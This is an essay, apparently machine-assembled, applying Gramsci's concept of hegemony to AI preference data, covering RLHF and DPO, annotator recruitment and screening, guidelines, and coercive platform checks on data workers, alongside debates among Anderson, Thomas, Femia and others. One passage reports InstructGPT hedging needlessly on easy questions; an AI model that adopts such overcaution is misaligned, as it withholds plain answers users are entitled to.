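# Gramsci's concept of hegemony and the worldview in AI preference data

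## Preference data and why Gramsci is brought into the discussion

Preference data record which of two or more outputs from an AI model a judge rated better. Companies that build chatbots use these records to turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions, declines some requests and takes a certain tone on contested subjects. The judges, called annotators, are usually paid workers, and those who contribute to a dataset are its annotator pool. Critics have asked whose outlook the resulting models carry. A few have turned for an answer to Antonio Gramsci, an Italian communist who wrote his main work in Mussolini's prisons. He used the word "hegemony" for the leadership of society by a dominant group whose outlook other groups accept, with coercion held in reserve.

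### From comparisons to a trained model

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model writes fluently, but it also reproduces whatever the text contained, including abuse and falsehoods. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Coyne (2026) divides into four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

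Suppose a user asks what to do about unpaid overtime. Answer A recommends speaking privately with the manager, and Answer B recommends talking to colleagues and joining a union. In the first step, annotators read both and choose the better one by some criterion, such as helpfulness. Neither answer has to be right. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the winning answer is often just the better of those shown.

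If several annotators judged the same pair, the developer then combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The data loses some detail at this stage. In its early work, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, had annotators mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one answer, then reduced these ratings to a win or loss for training.

In the third step the developer fits a reward model, a second model that gives any output a score. The early projects mostly relied on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

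P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers and exp is the exponential function. The chance that a judge picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives A a 73 per cent chance, two points 88 per cent, and three points 95 per cent. To fit the reward model, the training software works backwards from the annotators' choices, adjusting the model until those choices are as probable as possible. If seven annotators in ten preferred the quiet word with the manager, then for that pair on its own the best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 7/3, or about 0.85 points. The formula has no term for who did the judging. Each answer gets one score, and the finished reward model can score answers that no annotator read.

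The last step trains the language model itself. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. One comparison about overtime would make no visible difference, but thousands of comparisons that favour the same view could.

Many developers now use Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs and, as Coyne notes, skips the last two steps. The pairs still determine how the model changes, so the question of whose preferences they record remains.

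### Who does the judging

Developers have published little about the people who annotate preference data. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) covers the published documentation for six families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Chalkidis found details of the annotators for only a few early projects, from around 2022, and none for the most recent ones. The early pools had 30 to 40 people each, and developers hired most of them through online labour platforms such as Upwork and Mechanical Turk. Men and women were about equal in number, and the vast majority of annotators were under 35 and highly educated. One pool lived in the United States, and most members of another lived either there or in Southeast Asia. These early projects each collected roughly 50,000 to 200,000 comparisons, while some later datasets contain millions.

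In the better-documented projects, developers generally screened candidates for reading comprehension, grasp of the guidelines, and agreement with the developers' own ratings on a set of trial cases. Coyne distinguishes three ways a developer might treat annotators' judgments. They might extend the developer's own judgment to cases it has no time to review, provide evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or carry authority because the annotators stand in for the public. A developer that selects annotators for agreeing with it is treating their judgments in the first way, and can hardly present the results as a sample of public opinion. Anthropic's 2022 project was an exception, with no formal screening, in the hope that less selective recruitment would produce a more diverse group.

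The workforce has since changed. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, describes work at Mercor, an American company that sells training data to AI developers and says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, had lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT. On her first project, she joined several hundred people who were inventing questions a user might ask, writing an ideal answer to each, and listing in detail the criteria that made it ideal. Managers referred to the company whose model she was training only as "the client". On her next project, she rated real conversations for how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was suitable. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a similar workforce: professionals going through layoffs, underemployed writers, people stacking side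 jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees. The people judging in 2026 are therefore often well educated but short of secure work, which makes them hard to classify as a dominant or a subordinate group.

Developers introduced written criteria because chatbots trained on plain ratings, according to 凤凰网, sounded clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use. Programming was the exception, since a computer can check whether code runs. No such check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so developers began paying professionals to write criteria for judging them.

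AI models have also taken over much of the comparing. A developer can write a set of principles and have a model produce or judge answers by them. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Anthropic's version is Constitutional AI. Chalkidis concludes from the Llama and Qwen documentation that most of the data used for this kind of training is now model-generated. In the 2025 documents he examined for the newest Claude and GPT models, he found no account of whether or how the companies used human comparisons. Lambert wrote in 2026 that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest models.

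AI companies still pay for human work, however. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than a year before, and about 91 per cent of it came from companies that build foundation models, according to a financial document obtained by the news site The Information and reported by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Using an AI judge mostly shifts human judgment to the people who wrote its principles and the text it learned from. Anthropic's early constitution for Claude drew on the UN Declaration of Human Rights, which the company called one of the most representative sources of human values it could find. A Gramscian would ask how that document came to seem the obvious choice.

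Outsiders can check very little of this directly. Of the six model families Chalkidis examined, only Claude has any published preference data, from the 2022 project. Lambert knows of no open model, as of 2026, whose makers have released all of its human preference data and the methods they used to collect it. NVIDIA has published fairly large sets of human comparisons, called HelpSteer, but how closely they resemble the data the leading companies use is unknown. Claims about the outlook in frontier preference data therefore rest on old datasets, academic datasets, or inference from how the finished models behave.

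### Gramsci, and the writers who have applied him to AI

Gramsci grew up in hardship in Sardinia and moved to Turin on a student stipend in 1911. He left university for socialist journalism and championed the workers who occupied Turin's factories in 1919 and 1920, but the occupations failed. He became General Secretary of the Communist Party of Italy in 1924, and the Fascist authorities arrested him on 8 November 1926. Between 1929 and 1935, in prison and then in a clinic, he filled some three thousand pages of notebooks. He died in 1937. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Antonio Gramsci* explains that he had come to think the Russian model of revolution, a violent seizure of power during a crisis, would not work in the West. Two months before his arrest, he wrote that the ruling class in advanced capitalist countries had "political and organizational reserves" that Russia's had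 lacked. In the notebooks, he located those reserves largely in schools, churches, newspapers and private associations, which build consent to the existing order and so protect it when the economy fails.

The best-known attempt to apply this to language models is *Gramsci's Nightmare* (Zuckerman, 2025), a lecture that the American media scholar Ethan Zuckerman gave at the University of Copenhagen in November 2025. He argues that the models have absorbed the values of the people who wrote the open internet, including Wikipedia editors, bloggers, journalists and forum users. Because all large models draw on much the same text, they end up with much the same values, which are hard to remove. He adds that these values may become entrenched as models learn from text that other models wrote. His own blog is one of the sources, and supplies about 400,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process,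 in one widely used collection of web text.

All his evidence is about text. He cites an experiment in which researchers asked a model trained on that same web collection questions such as which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was the bad driver. The model favoured Jewish characters over Muslim ones. A model trained on the *New York Times* showed a smaller gap, and one trained on text from Al Jazeera showed none. This is decent evidence that the choice of text can bias a model before any annotator has seen it, but it has no bearing on what annotators add.

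One part of the lecture counts against looking for hegemony in preference data. Zuckerman thinks the values from pre-training are so hard to remove that Elon Musk's engineers could not train them out of the chatbot Grok and resorted to giving it explicit instructions. If he is right, later training of any kind may matter less than it seems. But he says only that it is "safe to assume" the engineers tried everything else first, and an assumption about what happened inside a private company is weak evidence.

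By contrast, *Propaganda is All You Need* (Kronlund-Drouault, 2024) likens preference tuning, including DPO, to propaganda. It applies Gramsci's concept of hegemony to alignment, the general name for making a model behave as its developers intend. Kronlund-Drouault tuned models on Marxist material in small experiments and reports that this politically directed training strongly changed their embedding space, the internal map on which related notions sit close together, and moved political notions relative to one another. So training on chosen examples can shift a model's politics, at least when the model is small and someone intends the shift. Ordinary annotators are not instructed to do this, but Gramsci's account is interesting because it describes how much influence a dominant outlook can have without a propagandist.

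*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk et al., 2023) comes closer to the data, though it draws on Ernesto Laclau, an Argentine political theorist who reworked Gramsci. Laclau used "empty signifier" for a word, such as "freedom", that is loose enough for people with different demands to rally to it. Kirk and colleagues treat "alignment" as one of these words. Everybody is in favour of it, so the question of which values a model should follow becomes a question of whose. They also draw a practical distinction that bears on every preference dataset. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a definition of a term like "harmful" set by the people who commission the data, while in descriptive annotation they answer as they themselves see it. Chalkidis's audit suggests why this matters. All six families pursue some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but their developers rarely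 explain what should give way when these conflict, so somebody has to decide what those words mean. Kirk and colleagues' vocabulary is useful for asking who decides, but it is not evidence that one group's answer prevails.

In *Senso comune artificiale*, Murru and Selva (2025) asked ChatGPT and Claude about surrogacy while posing as users of different sexes and political views. They found that the same legal, ethical and socio-economic framings recurred, with adjustments based on stereotypes of the user, and they call the result an artificial common sense. However, a finished answer is not enough to determine whether its slant came from web text, annotators or written principles. In *Autocompleting inequality*, Zajko does discuss human feedback, which he describes as a form of social ordering driven above all by commercial aims, but he does not draw on Gramsci.

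The argument about preference data therefore has to be made separately from Zuckerman's. Bloggers and Wikipedia editors wrote for their own reasons, and most did not know that a machine would learn from their writing. Annotators are paid to follow instructions, and are often tested first on whether they agree with the people instructing them. Their work could involve both consent and coercion, and we cannot infer how much of each from web text.

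In the unpaid overtime example, most of a pool of annotators might prefer the quiet word with the manager. They may sincerely think it sensible, as most people around them do. They may privately favour the union but choose what they think the client wants. Or the developer may have hired people who tend to trust managers, when a different pool would have chosen differently. The dataset would look the same in each case, so we can't tell from it whether the annotators accept the outlook it records, somebody imposed that outlook on them, or it is an accident of recruitment.

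## Hegemony: leadership by consent with force in reserve

A dataset can look the same whether people accepted a worldview or had it imposed on them, so we need a clear idea of both before asking which happened. Gramsci never defined hegemony in a single place. He wrote his notebooks in fragments, subject to prison censorship, and used the word in senses that do not quite agree. His readers have had to assemble a definition from a handful of passages, and they still argue about how the passages fit together.

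### A word borrowed from the Russians

The term predates Gramsci. The British historian Perry Anderson showed in *The Antinomies of Antonio Gramsci* (1976) that Russian Marxists were using *gegemoniya* by 1901 for the leading part that industrial workers should take in overthrowing the Tsar. The workers could not win without the peasants and could not rely on threats to keep them as allies, so the word already implied persuasion and compromise. In 1922 the Communist International, at a congress Gramsci attended, applied it in passing to the hold that the owners of industry had over their workers. In prison he developed that remark into a theory of how capitalist societies hold together. He could also draw on nineteenth-century Italian thinkers, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, had used the word for gradually winning the nation's consent to the new state.

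Anderson sees a danger in applying the term "hegemony" to the West as well as Russia. Workers and peasants under the Tsar could be allies because their interests were compatible, but on any Marxist view the interests of employers and workers are incompatible. When a term for leading allies was extended to ruling opponents, it kept the suggestion that this is mostly done by persuasion. The warning applies to anyone who borrows the term, since it can make a relationship between very unequal parties sound more agreeable than it is.

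### Consent, prestige and the armour of coercion

Gramsci comes closest to defining hegemony in a note on intellectuals, on page 12 of the 1971 English translation, now reissued as *Selections from the Prison Notebooks* (1999). He used "intellectuals" to mean anyone whose work is to organise or instruct other people, including managers, engineers, priests and officials as well as scholars. He calls them the dominant group's "deputies". They organise the "spontaneous" consent of most of the population to the direction in which the dominant group takes social life. They also run the state's coercive machinery, which disciplines groups that do not consent "either actively or passively".

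Gramsci himself put the quotation marks around "spontaneous". People who consent feel that they are following their own judgment, and nobody is forcing them, but somebody has prepared their consent. In a later note he writes of the "perfect preparation" of this same spontaneous consent. He attributes it to the dominant group's prestige and the confidence that comes with prestige, and he traces both to the group's position in production. People trust factory owners' opinions about the economy partly because the owners run much of it, which is different from having heard their arguments and found them sound.

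People who go along with the direction of society without ever having thought about it are consenting passively in this sense. The coercive apparatus covers everyone, including people who have never caused it any trouble. Gramsci says that it exists "in anticipation of moments of crisis", when spontaneous consent has failed.

Gramsci defines the state, in its full sense, as political society (government, courts, police and army) plus civil society, "in other words hegemony protected by the armour of coercion". The definition appears in a note about a future in which the coercive part of the state might gradually wither away. He could therefore imagine consent without coercion behind it, though he did not think any existing class society had achieved this.

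Gramsci's wording supports both including coercion in hegemony and treating it as separate. Riley, in *Hegemony and Democracy in Gramsci's Prison Notebooks*, starts from the passage in which Gramsci says that a group's supremacy shows itself both as "domination" and as "intellectual and moral leadership". On this reading, hegemony means leadership alone. Pass (2019), in *Reexaminando la Conceptualización de la Hegemonía de Antonio Gramsci*, says that equating hegemony with consensual leadership is a widespread error that reduces power to control over ideas. He holds that hegemony has material roots and that coercion underpins it. Pass's broader definition is safer to work with, because anyone who leaves force out will tend to stop looking for it and then count quiet compliance as consent.

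### What the leading group gives up

Prestige alone is not enough. On page 161 Gramsci writes that a group seeking hegemony must take account of the interests of those it wants to lead, and must make sacrifices "of an economic-corporate kind". Economic-corporate interests are the narrow, immediate interests of a trade or class, such as this year's profits. For example, leaders pay higher wages, accept shorter hours or put up with a tax. But the compromise "cannot touch the essential", which for Gramsci was the leading group's decisive role in the economy. An employer's concession may therefore benefit workers and still leave the employer in charge.

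Gramsci mentions Bismarck and Disraeli as statesmen who took on the "protection" of the working classes against the excesses of capitalism. Bismarck's Germany is a good test of the definition because the policy did not do what he wanted. He had socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers banned in 1878, then introduced sickness insurance for workers in 1883 and old-age pensions in 1889. The concessions were real, the coercion was severe, and the factories stayed with their owners. Yet the Social Democratic vote rose from about half a million in 1877 to 1.4 million in 1890. The policy may well have won over some workers who never voted socialist, and the party might have grown faster without the pensions. Even so, a group may attempt hegemony and not achieve it, because a government can combine concessions with the threat of force and still fail to win the consent of a large part of the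 people it is trying to lead.

### Anderson's three versions, and Thomas's reply

Anderson found three incompatible accounts in Gramsci's notebooks of where consent and coercion are located in hegemony and how they are connected.

In Gramsci's best-known notes, civil society produces consent through schools, churches and newspapers, while the state coerces through police and courts. Anderson thinks the state produces consent too, through parliament, which he considers the most persuasive institution of all. In his view, voters in a Western democracy believe that they govern themselves, and this belief does more to reconcile them to the social order than any newspaper.

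In other notes, Gramsci places hegemony in both civil society and the state and redefines it as a combination of force and consent. Anderson grants that this corrects the neglect of the state, but he objects that it wrongly places coercion in civil society too. He follows Max Weber in defining the state as the body with a monopoly on legitimate violence, and so holds that a church or a newspaper cannot lawfully use force.

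In other notes Gramsci drops the boundary and writes that civil society and the state are "one and the same". Anderson considers this the most harmful version. If every school, union and film studio is part of the state, nobody can say what changed when Mussolini abolished free unions and parties and absorbed what was left. Gramsci, who was in prison because of that change, understood it whenever he wrote about Fascism directly.

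In Anderson's own solution, civil society and the state both produce consent, but only the state coerces. He compares this arrangement to a currency backed by gold. People use paper notes every day and most never see the gold, but it gives the notes their value, and in a panic people rush to the bank to demand it. Similarly, a parliamentary democracy runs on consent from day to day. The state's monopoly of force backs that consent by limiting what anyone can do against the system, and in a revolutionary crisis the state deploys the army.

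The analogy is good and shows clearly what "in reserve" means, but the claim that only the state coerces is weaker. Gramsci wrote that leaders of private organisations also have coercive sanctions at their disposal, "ranging even up to the death penalty". He was writing in a country where Fascist squads had burned down union offices. Anderson answers that the squads could do so only because the police let them. That is fair about arson but less convincing about dismissal, expulsion or the blacklist, which private bodies use every day without police help. Employers therefore coerce too, if coercion means securing conformity by a penalty or the threat of one.

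The fullest reply to Anderson is Peter Thomas's book *The Gramscian Moment* (2009), which Hartley, in *Gramsci*, describes as a prolonged critique of Anderson and of the French Marxist Louis Althusser. Thomas argues that the notebooks contain a single theory rather than three rival ones. It is a theory of what Gramsci called the integral state, in which political and civil society form a unity but keep their differences. Gramsci meant "not their identity or fusion", Thomas writes in a sentence quoted by Progress in Political Economy. We can separate persuasion from force when we analyse a society, but each depends on the other. A group wins allies partly because it can hold off their common opponents, and having those allies helps it do so.

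A mostly admiring reviewer for the socialist group Workers' Liberty thinks that "dialectical unity" is a vague phrase that glosses over Anderson's main point. Parliamentary democracies keep politics partly separate from economics, and public life from private. Workers have used this separation to build their own unions and parties, and a theory of one integral state makes the separation hard to see.

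Thomas's reading fits at least one passage better than Anderson's. Gramsci's remark that civil society and the state are the same comes from an argument against free-traders, who said that the economy was a private matter for the state to leave alone. He replies that *laissez-faire* is itself a kind of regulation, which governments introduce by law and maintain by force. His point is that markets depend on courts, and it doesn't commit him to treating a parish church as part of the government. But in another note he writes that civil society "is the State itself", which is hard to reconcile with Thomas's reading. Gramsci's usage probably wavered, as Anderson says, but around a fairly stable idea, as Thomas says. They agree on what matters most for applying the concept: consent in a class society never operates without force behind it, and the people who consent need not notice that force.

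### Fear, habit and conviction

Suppose three employees of one firm each work an unpaid hour every evening without complaining. Anna expects to lose her job if she objects. Ben has stayed late since his first week and has never thought about it. Carla believes that the firm is having a hard year and that a decent employee helps out. A record of their hours would not show these differences.

The political theorist Joseph Femia, in *Gramsci's Political Thought* (1981), sorts conformity along these lines. People may conform because they fear a penalty, because they have seldom considered doing anything else, or because they agree to some degree with the arrangement. He places Gramsci's consent in the third group, so Carla is the clearest case of it. Her agreement can still fall well short of conviction, since she need not have looked at the firm's accounts or have a view on how companies should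 be run. Femia thinks that much of the consent Gramsci saw in modern capitalist countries was this thin. People went along more because they lacked the ideas to turn their discontent into an alternative than because the social order expressed their hopes.

The three employees behave differently once circumstances change. If the company guarantees all of them their jobs, Anna goes home on time. If a new colleague starts leaving at five, Ben may do the same within the week. Carla stays late until she stops believing that the company is having a hard year, perhaps when the directors award themselves a bonus.

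Ben is hard to classify, because Gramsci's word "passively" seems to include him among those who consent, while Femia's categories seem to exclude him. Riley would certainly exclude him. He reads hegemony as a rational kind of leadership, which followers accept because they understand it, and which therefore needs pluralism and democracy. This reading fits the hegemony Gramsci hoped a workers' movement would one day exercise better than the kind he thought he saw around him, which relied on religion and proverb. A reasonable compromise is to ask Ben why he stays. His habit counts as passive consent if he defends the unpaid hour in terms his employers would recognise ("you don't get anywhere by watching the clock"), because that shows some acceptance, and as mere habit if he offers no defence.

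### Four neighbouring ideas

Several other theories explain why people put up with arrangements that favour somebody else. They overlap with Gramsci's enough that easy cases fit all of the theories, and the differences only show up in hard cases.

Hegemony differs from false consciousness, the term Marxists since Engels have used for mistaken beliefs that keep people from seeing their real situation. In January 1914 Henry Ford began offering workers in Detroit five dollars a day, about double what they had been earning, and sent investigators to their homes to check that they were sober, thrifty and respectable. A worker who concluded that he was better off with Ford than anywhere else was probably right. He might also have come to think that a man owed his employer sobriety. He would then have adopted Ford's idea of a good life without being misled about much. We can call this hegemony if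 we know whose outlook it was and how the worker came by it. To call it false consciousness, we would also have to know what his real interests were, and whether they lay in a union, which Ford fought until 1941. Gramsci had little patience with treating politics as a series of swindles, which he complained reduced criticism to "prying into the pockets of public figures".

Propaganda is deliberate, and somebody directs it. During Britain's General Strike of 1926, Winston Churchill wanted the government to take over the young BBC, but the cabinet decided against it. John Reith, who ran the company, still kept the Labour leader Ramsay MacDonald off the air, and wrote in his diary that ministers "know that they can trust us not to be really impartial". The government didn't need to send him instructions, as a propagandist would have, because he largely shared its view of what a responsible broadcaster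 does in an emergency. Its power to commandeer the service stayed in the background. This makes the BBC a case of hegemony among broadcasters, though not a pure one, because Reith also knew the government could take over if he misjudged the mood. The example doesn't show whether the strikers who were listening accepted the same view.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu used the term "symbolic power" for the power that makes a social ranking seem natural to the people at the bottom of it. His best example comes from Pau, in south-western France. In 1974 the mayor honoured a local poet with a speech in Béarnais, the regional language, and the local newspaper reported that the audience was greatly moved. Most of them had grown up with Béarnais. Bourdieu points out that the gesture could move them only if they already took it for granted that official speeches belong in French, and that a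 farmer speaking Béarnais at the market would have moved nobody. A Gramscian could also treat the case as an example of hegemony, since French schools had spread the ranking, sometimes by punishing children for speaking as their parents did, and fluent French did lead to better jobs. Gramsci and Bourdieu disagree about what might undo people's acceptance of such a ranking. Gramsci thought that people could work towards a critical outlook from the practical good sense they already had. Bourdieu thought that dispositions learned in childhood become part of a person's accent and posture, and that argument can hardly change them.

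In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes describes three dimensions of power. People can win an open dispute, keep an issue off the agenda, or, in the third dimension, shape what others want so that they have no grievance to raise. He drew on Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago acted against its smoke in 1949. Gary, which US Steel had built and still dominated, waited until 1962, although the company hardly had to say anything. For Lukes, this counts as power if the company's position kept residents from pursuing their interest in clean air. Hegemony also requires consent. If the people of Gary kept quiet because they were afraid that the mill would close, US Steel had power over them without their consent. If they had come to see smoke as a sign of prosperity and trusted the company to know what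 was good for Gary, it was leading them in Gramsci's sense.

### The dominant ideology objection

All these theories assume that what subordinate groups believe helps keep an unequal society in order. Nicholas Abercrombie, Stephen Hill and Bryan Turner thought this assumption mostly wrong. In *The Dominant Ideology Thesis* (1980) they looked at feudal, early capitalist and late capitalist societies, with Britain as their main case, and concluded that ruling ideas are believed mainly by the rulers themselves. Medieval peasants were poorly instructed Christians, and the Church's teaching on marriage and legitimacy mattered far more to landed families, who needed to pass on their estates intact. Victorian workers had their own culture and adopted rather little of their employers' individualism. By the time mass schooling and broadcasting could have taught workers a dominant ideology, that ideology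 had lost most of its coherence. The three argued that subordinate groups did not revolt more often mainly because they needed to earn a living, a pressure Marx had called the dull compulsion of economic relations.

Jon Beasley-Murray, a scholar of Latin American politics, goes further. He claims that "There is no hegemony and never has been", and that social order has always rested on habit and feeling, never on ideology. Thomas, who quotes him in *After (Post) Hegemony*, replies that Beasley-Murray has taken his idea of hegemony from Ernesto Laclau and treats it as a complete system of power, whereas for Gramsci it was a political strategy. This answers the more sweeping claim but not the economic one. Even Anderson concedes that the pressure to earn a living fits neither of Gramsci's categories, since it is neither armed force nor cultural persuasion.

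A defender of Gramsci can point out that he never supposed that subordinate groups fully accept the ruling philosophy. He thought that people often profess a borrowed outlook but act on a different one, which he called contradictory consciousness. The sociologist Michael Mann found some evidence for this in 1970, when he reviewed surveys from Britain and the United States. Working-class respondents endorsed the prevailing values more readily in general terms than when a question touched their own lives. But Abercrombie and his colleagues would say that such patchy agreement is too weak to hold a society together.

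The stronger part of the reply is that the dull compulsion itself relies on law and force, as Gramsci told the free-traders, and doesn't explain everything that happens at work. Tenants have to pay rent because a court will evict them if they don't. The need for wages explains why Anna, Ben and Carla turn up in the morning, but not why Carla thinks the firm is entitled to her evening, or why one workforce strikes over an unpaid hour that another hardly notices.

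The objection therefore defeats the stronger claim that order depends mainly on shared belief. It does not defeat the weaker claim that acceptance makes rule easier and more stable, and affects what rulers can ask for. But falling back on the weaker claim creates a problem, because the less agreement consent requires, the harder it is to find a quiet population that isn't consenting. James Scott, an anthropologist and political scientist, argued that much apparent acceptance is a performance for the powerful.

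If ruling ideas are held mostly by better-off and better-educated people, highly educated annotator pools like the early ones Chalkidis described would bring those ideas into a preference dataset even if no group had led another. The case for hegemony would then depend on finding the same outlook among annotators from subordinate groups.

### Five conditions

To call an outlook hegemonic is to make several claims at once, and any of them may turn out to be false.

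1. There is a dominant group whose interests the outlook serves. In *Gramsci and the political*, Thomas describes how a class presents its own interests, above all in private property, as valid for the whole of society. An opinion that is merely popular, and serves no group in particular, does not qualify.

2. Identifiable institutions spread the outlook. For Gramsci these were chiefly the institutions of civil society. Without some such route, a resemblance between what the dominant group thinks and what others think may be a coincidence.

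3. Subordinate groups accept it, at least passively. Organised workers in Bismarck's Germany did not. If only the dominant group holds the outlook, Abercrombie, Hill and Turner are right, and it is simply that group's own culture.

4. They accept it because of the dominant group's prestige and because of real concessions. This is a claim about causes, so finding that people agree does not establish it. Anna's silence about her unpaid hour fails the test, since all that keeps her quiet is the prospect of dismissal.

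5. Coercion stands in reserve. The penalty may come from the state or from a private body, and most people never meet it. Where rulers have to use it every day, they are dominating rather than leading. Where there is no penalty at all, people are free to ignore the outlook, and its success is closer to that of a fashion. A company that can stop sending work to an annotator whose ratings it dislikes has a penalty available. That does not tell us whether the annotators who keep their jobs are afraid of it.

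## Whether annotators consent or comply

A company can steer its annotators when it hires them, while they work, and when it decides whether to pay them. If most annotators prefer a response that suggests talking privately to a manager over one that suggests going to a union, this steering may explain their preference better than a shared outlook does. Hegemony explains the preference only if the company rarely has to use penalties, so we need to know how often it penalizes annotators and whether they would answer the same way without penalties.

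### Hiring people who agree

The best-documented screening of annotators was for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors, called labellers. Candidates flagged passages likely to arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political ones, and ranked model answers by quality. To pass, they had to agree with the researchers' own flags and rankings 75 per cent of the time. They also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of seven, with six as the pass mark. Finally, candidates listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI did not apply the pass marks strictly.

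Of the 19 labellers who later answered a survey about their backgrounds, only about one in six was American. Filipinos and Bangladeshis were the largest groups. OpenAI had hired these contractors partly because they ranked answers much as its own researchers did. A Gramscian therefore cannot treat their agreement with researchers at an American company as evidence that the researchers' outlook had spread to anyone.

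OpenAI also hired a second group of labellers from the same suppliers without screening them. The screened labellers agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time and the unscreened ones 77.3 per cent, a gap wider than the margin of error on either figure. Choosing at random between two answers would produce agreement half the time. If every pair were equally hard and nobody declared a tie, labellers who each picked the more popular answer 84 per cent of the time would agree on about 73 per cent of pairs. So labellers could agree this much without screening. The unscreened group may already have shared most of the researchers' standards, which would fit the hegemony account, or they may have judged easier pairs.

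Companies disclose little about more recent hiring. Anthropic mentions only "data work platforms" that engage and manage the workers, according to Chalkidis. Academic projects disclose more. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which collected conversations between people and chatbots, recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk who had "Master" status, at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of at least 98 per cent. The approval rate is the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted, so someone with 1,000 tasks can have had no more than 20 rejections. This rule favours people who have seldom displeased clients, whatever those clients wanted.

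### What the guidelines settle

During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI first told labellers producing training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations, because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". If a user asked for a persuasive article claiming that a vaccine causes infertility, a labeller should favour a fluent article under the first rule and an answer that corrects the claim under the second, and could do both without changing their own opinion of vaccines.

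Instructions to annotators can also affect a model's behavior in ways that look like a person's temperament. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged on easy questions partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Someone who saw only the model might have attributed the hedging to the caution of highly educated annotators.

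Guidelines can't cover everything, so labellers sometimes have to rely on their own judgment. For borderline cases, OpenAI told them to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, and otherwise to use their best judgment. The comparison isn't neutral, since few people expect a customer assistant to recommend joining a union. Anthropic's researchers gave annotators much more freedom in their 2022 project, mostly letting them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, although the researchers discussed hard cases with annotators in a chat channel.

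Developers now seem to leave less to annotators' judgment. Lambert says that when developers buy preference data, they first agree with the supplier on intricate documents full of details, corner cases and priorities. The supplier then delivers the data in weekly batches, and a typical small contract runs for about six weeks and is worth about $500,000. The first weeks are partly for calibration, and buyers expect to discard a larger share of the early data than of the later data. Annotators learn what the buyer wants during the contract, and much of what they produced before learning it is never used to train the model. The criteria that professionals now write for companies such as Mercor narrow the choice further, at least for whoever applies them.

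Hua and Raley (2026), in *Optimization Is Not All You Need*, liken preference annotation to Bourdieu's account of how schools impose a standard language. Hua works at Scale AI, one of the firms that supplied OpenAI's labellers. Hua and Raley point out that contract workers and specialists produce preferences under guidelines that codify what counts as helpful or correct, and that labour markets favour annotators with educated, English-speaking sensibilities. These are different sources of bias. The comparison with school suits the second better, because Bourdieu's pupils came to feel that their own speech was inferior, whereas an annotator can apply a style guide without adopting its standards.

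### Tests, rejected work and pay

A company has good reason to check annotators' work, but how it checks affects the answers they learn to give. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) draws on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mostly with data workers on three online platforms in Venezuela and at an outsourcing company in Argentina. The three platforms used the same automatic checks. They repeated items a worker had already labelled and treated a different answer as spam. They slipped in items whose answers had been fixed beforehand. They also compared workers' answers and took the most common one as correct.

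When answers are checked against the majority's, workers have a reason to give the answer they expect from others instead of their own. A worker who thinks a post is hateful, but expects most others to let it pass, does better by letting it pass. Workers understood this well, and in private groups they shared guides on how to avoid bans and keep their answers close to the majority's. The guides were in Spanish because the instructions were usually in English. A dataset made this way could show strong agreement on a view that most of the workers privately reject, if each expects the others to give it.

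Clients' own categories could be just as hard for workers to accept. A worker called Gonzalo said that, in a task to identify hateful posts, the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark a worker wrong for disagreeing. An engineer at a German company that buys such data defined noise as "what doesn't fit your guidelines."

Every platform worker Miceli and Posada interviewed reported frequent bans from tasks. One client wrote "We value your individual opinion" in instructions that also threatened to ban anyone who gave low-quality answers and withhold their pay. Workers could not withdraw their earnings until they reached a minimum of between $5 and $12, and a ban before that point cost them whatever they had accumulated. One worker, Juan, lost his account despite a high accuracy score. He never learned why, and said that the platform banned people who asked.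 Workers earned about $20 a week on average, when the Venezuelan minimum wage was around a dollar a month, so few of them could afford to leave. Under hegemony as Gramsci describes it, coercion is mostly held in reserve. These platforms used it routinely, so by his standard they dominate their workers more than they lead them.

Most of these tasks involved classifying pictures or posts, and Miceli and Posada did their research before ChatGPT appeared. One platform did ask workers to choose the better of two lists of search suggestions, which is close to preference annotation. It is hard to establish how much of this holds for preference data in 2026. *SimulatorArena* paid its workers about $20 an hour. The researchers used an OpenAI model to look for poor submissions, checked the rest themselves, removed what fell short and barred the workers responsible, about 6 per cent of the total. *SimulatorArena*'s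 workers were far better off than the Venezuelans, but they faced the same penalty. OpenAI's labellers seem to have been content with their conditions. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 17 agreed that their pay was fair and nobody disagreed, but more than half of the team didn't reply.

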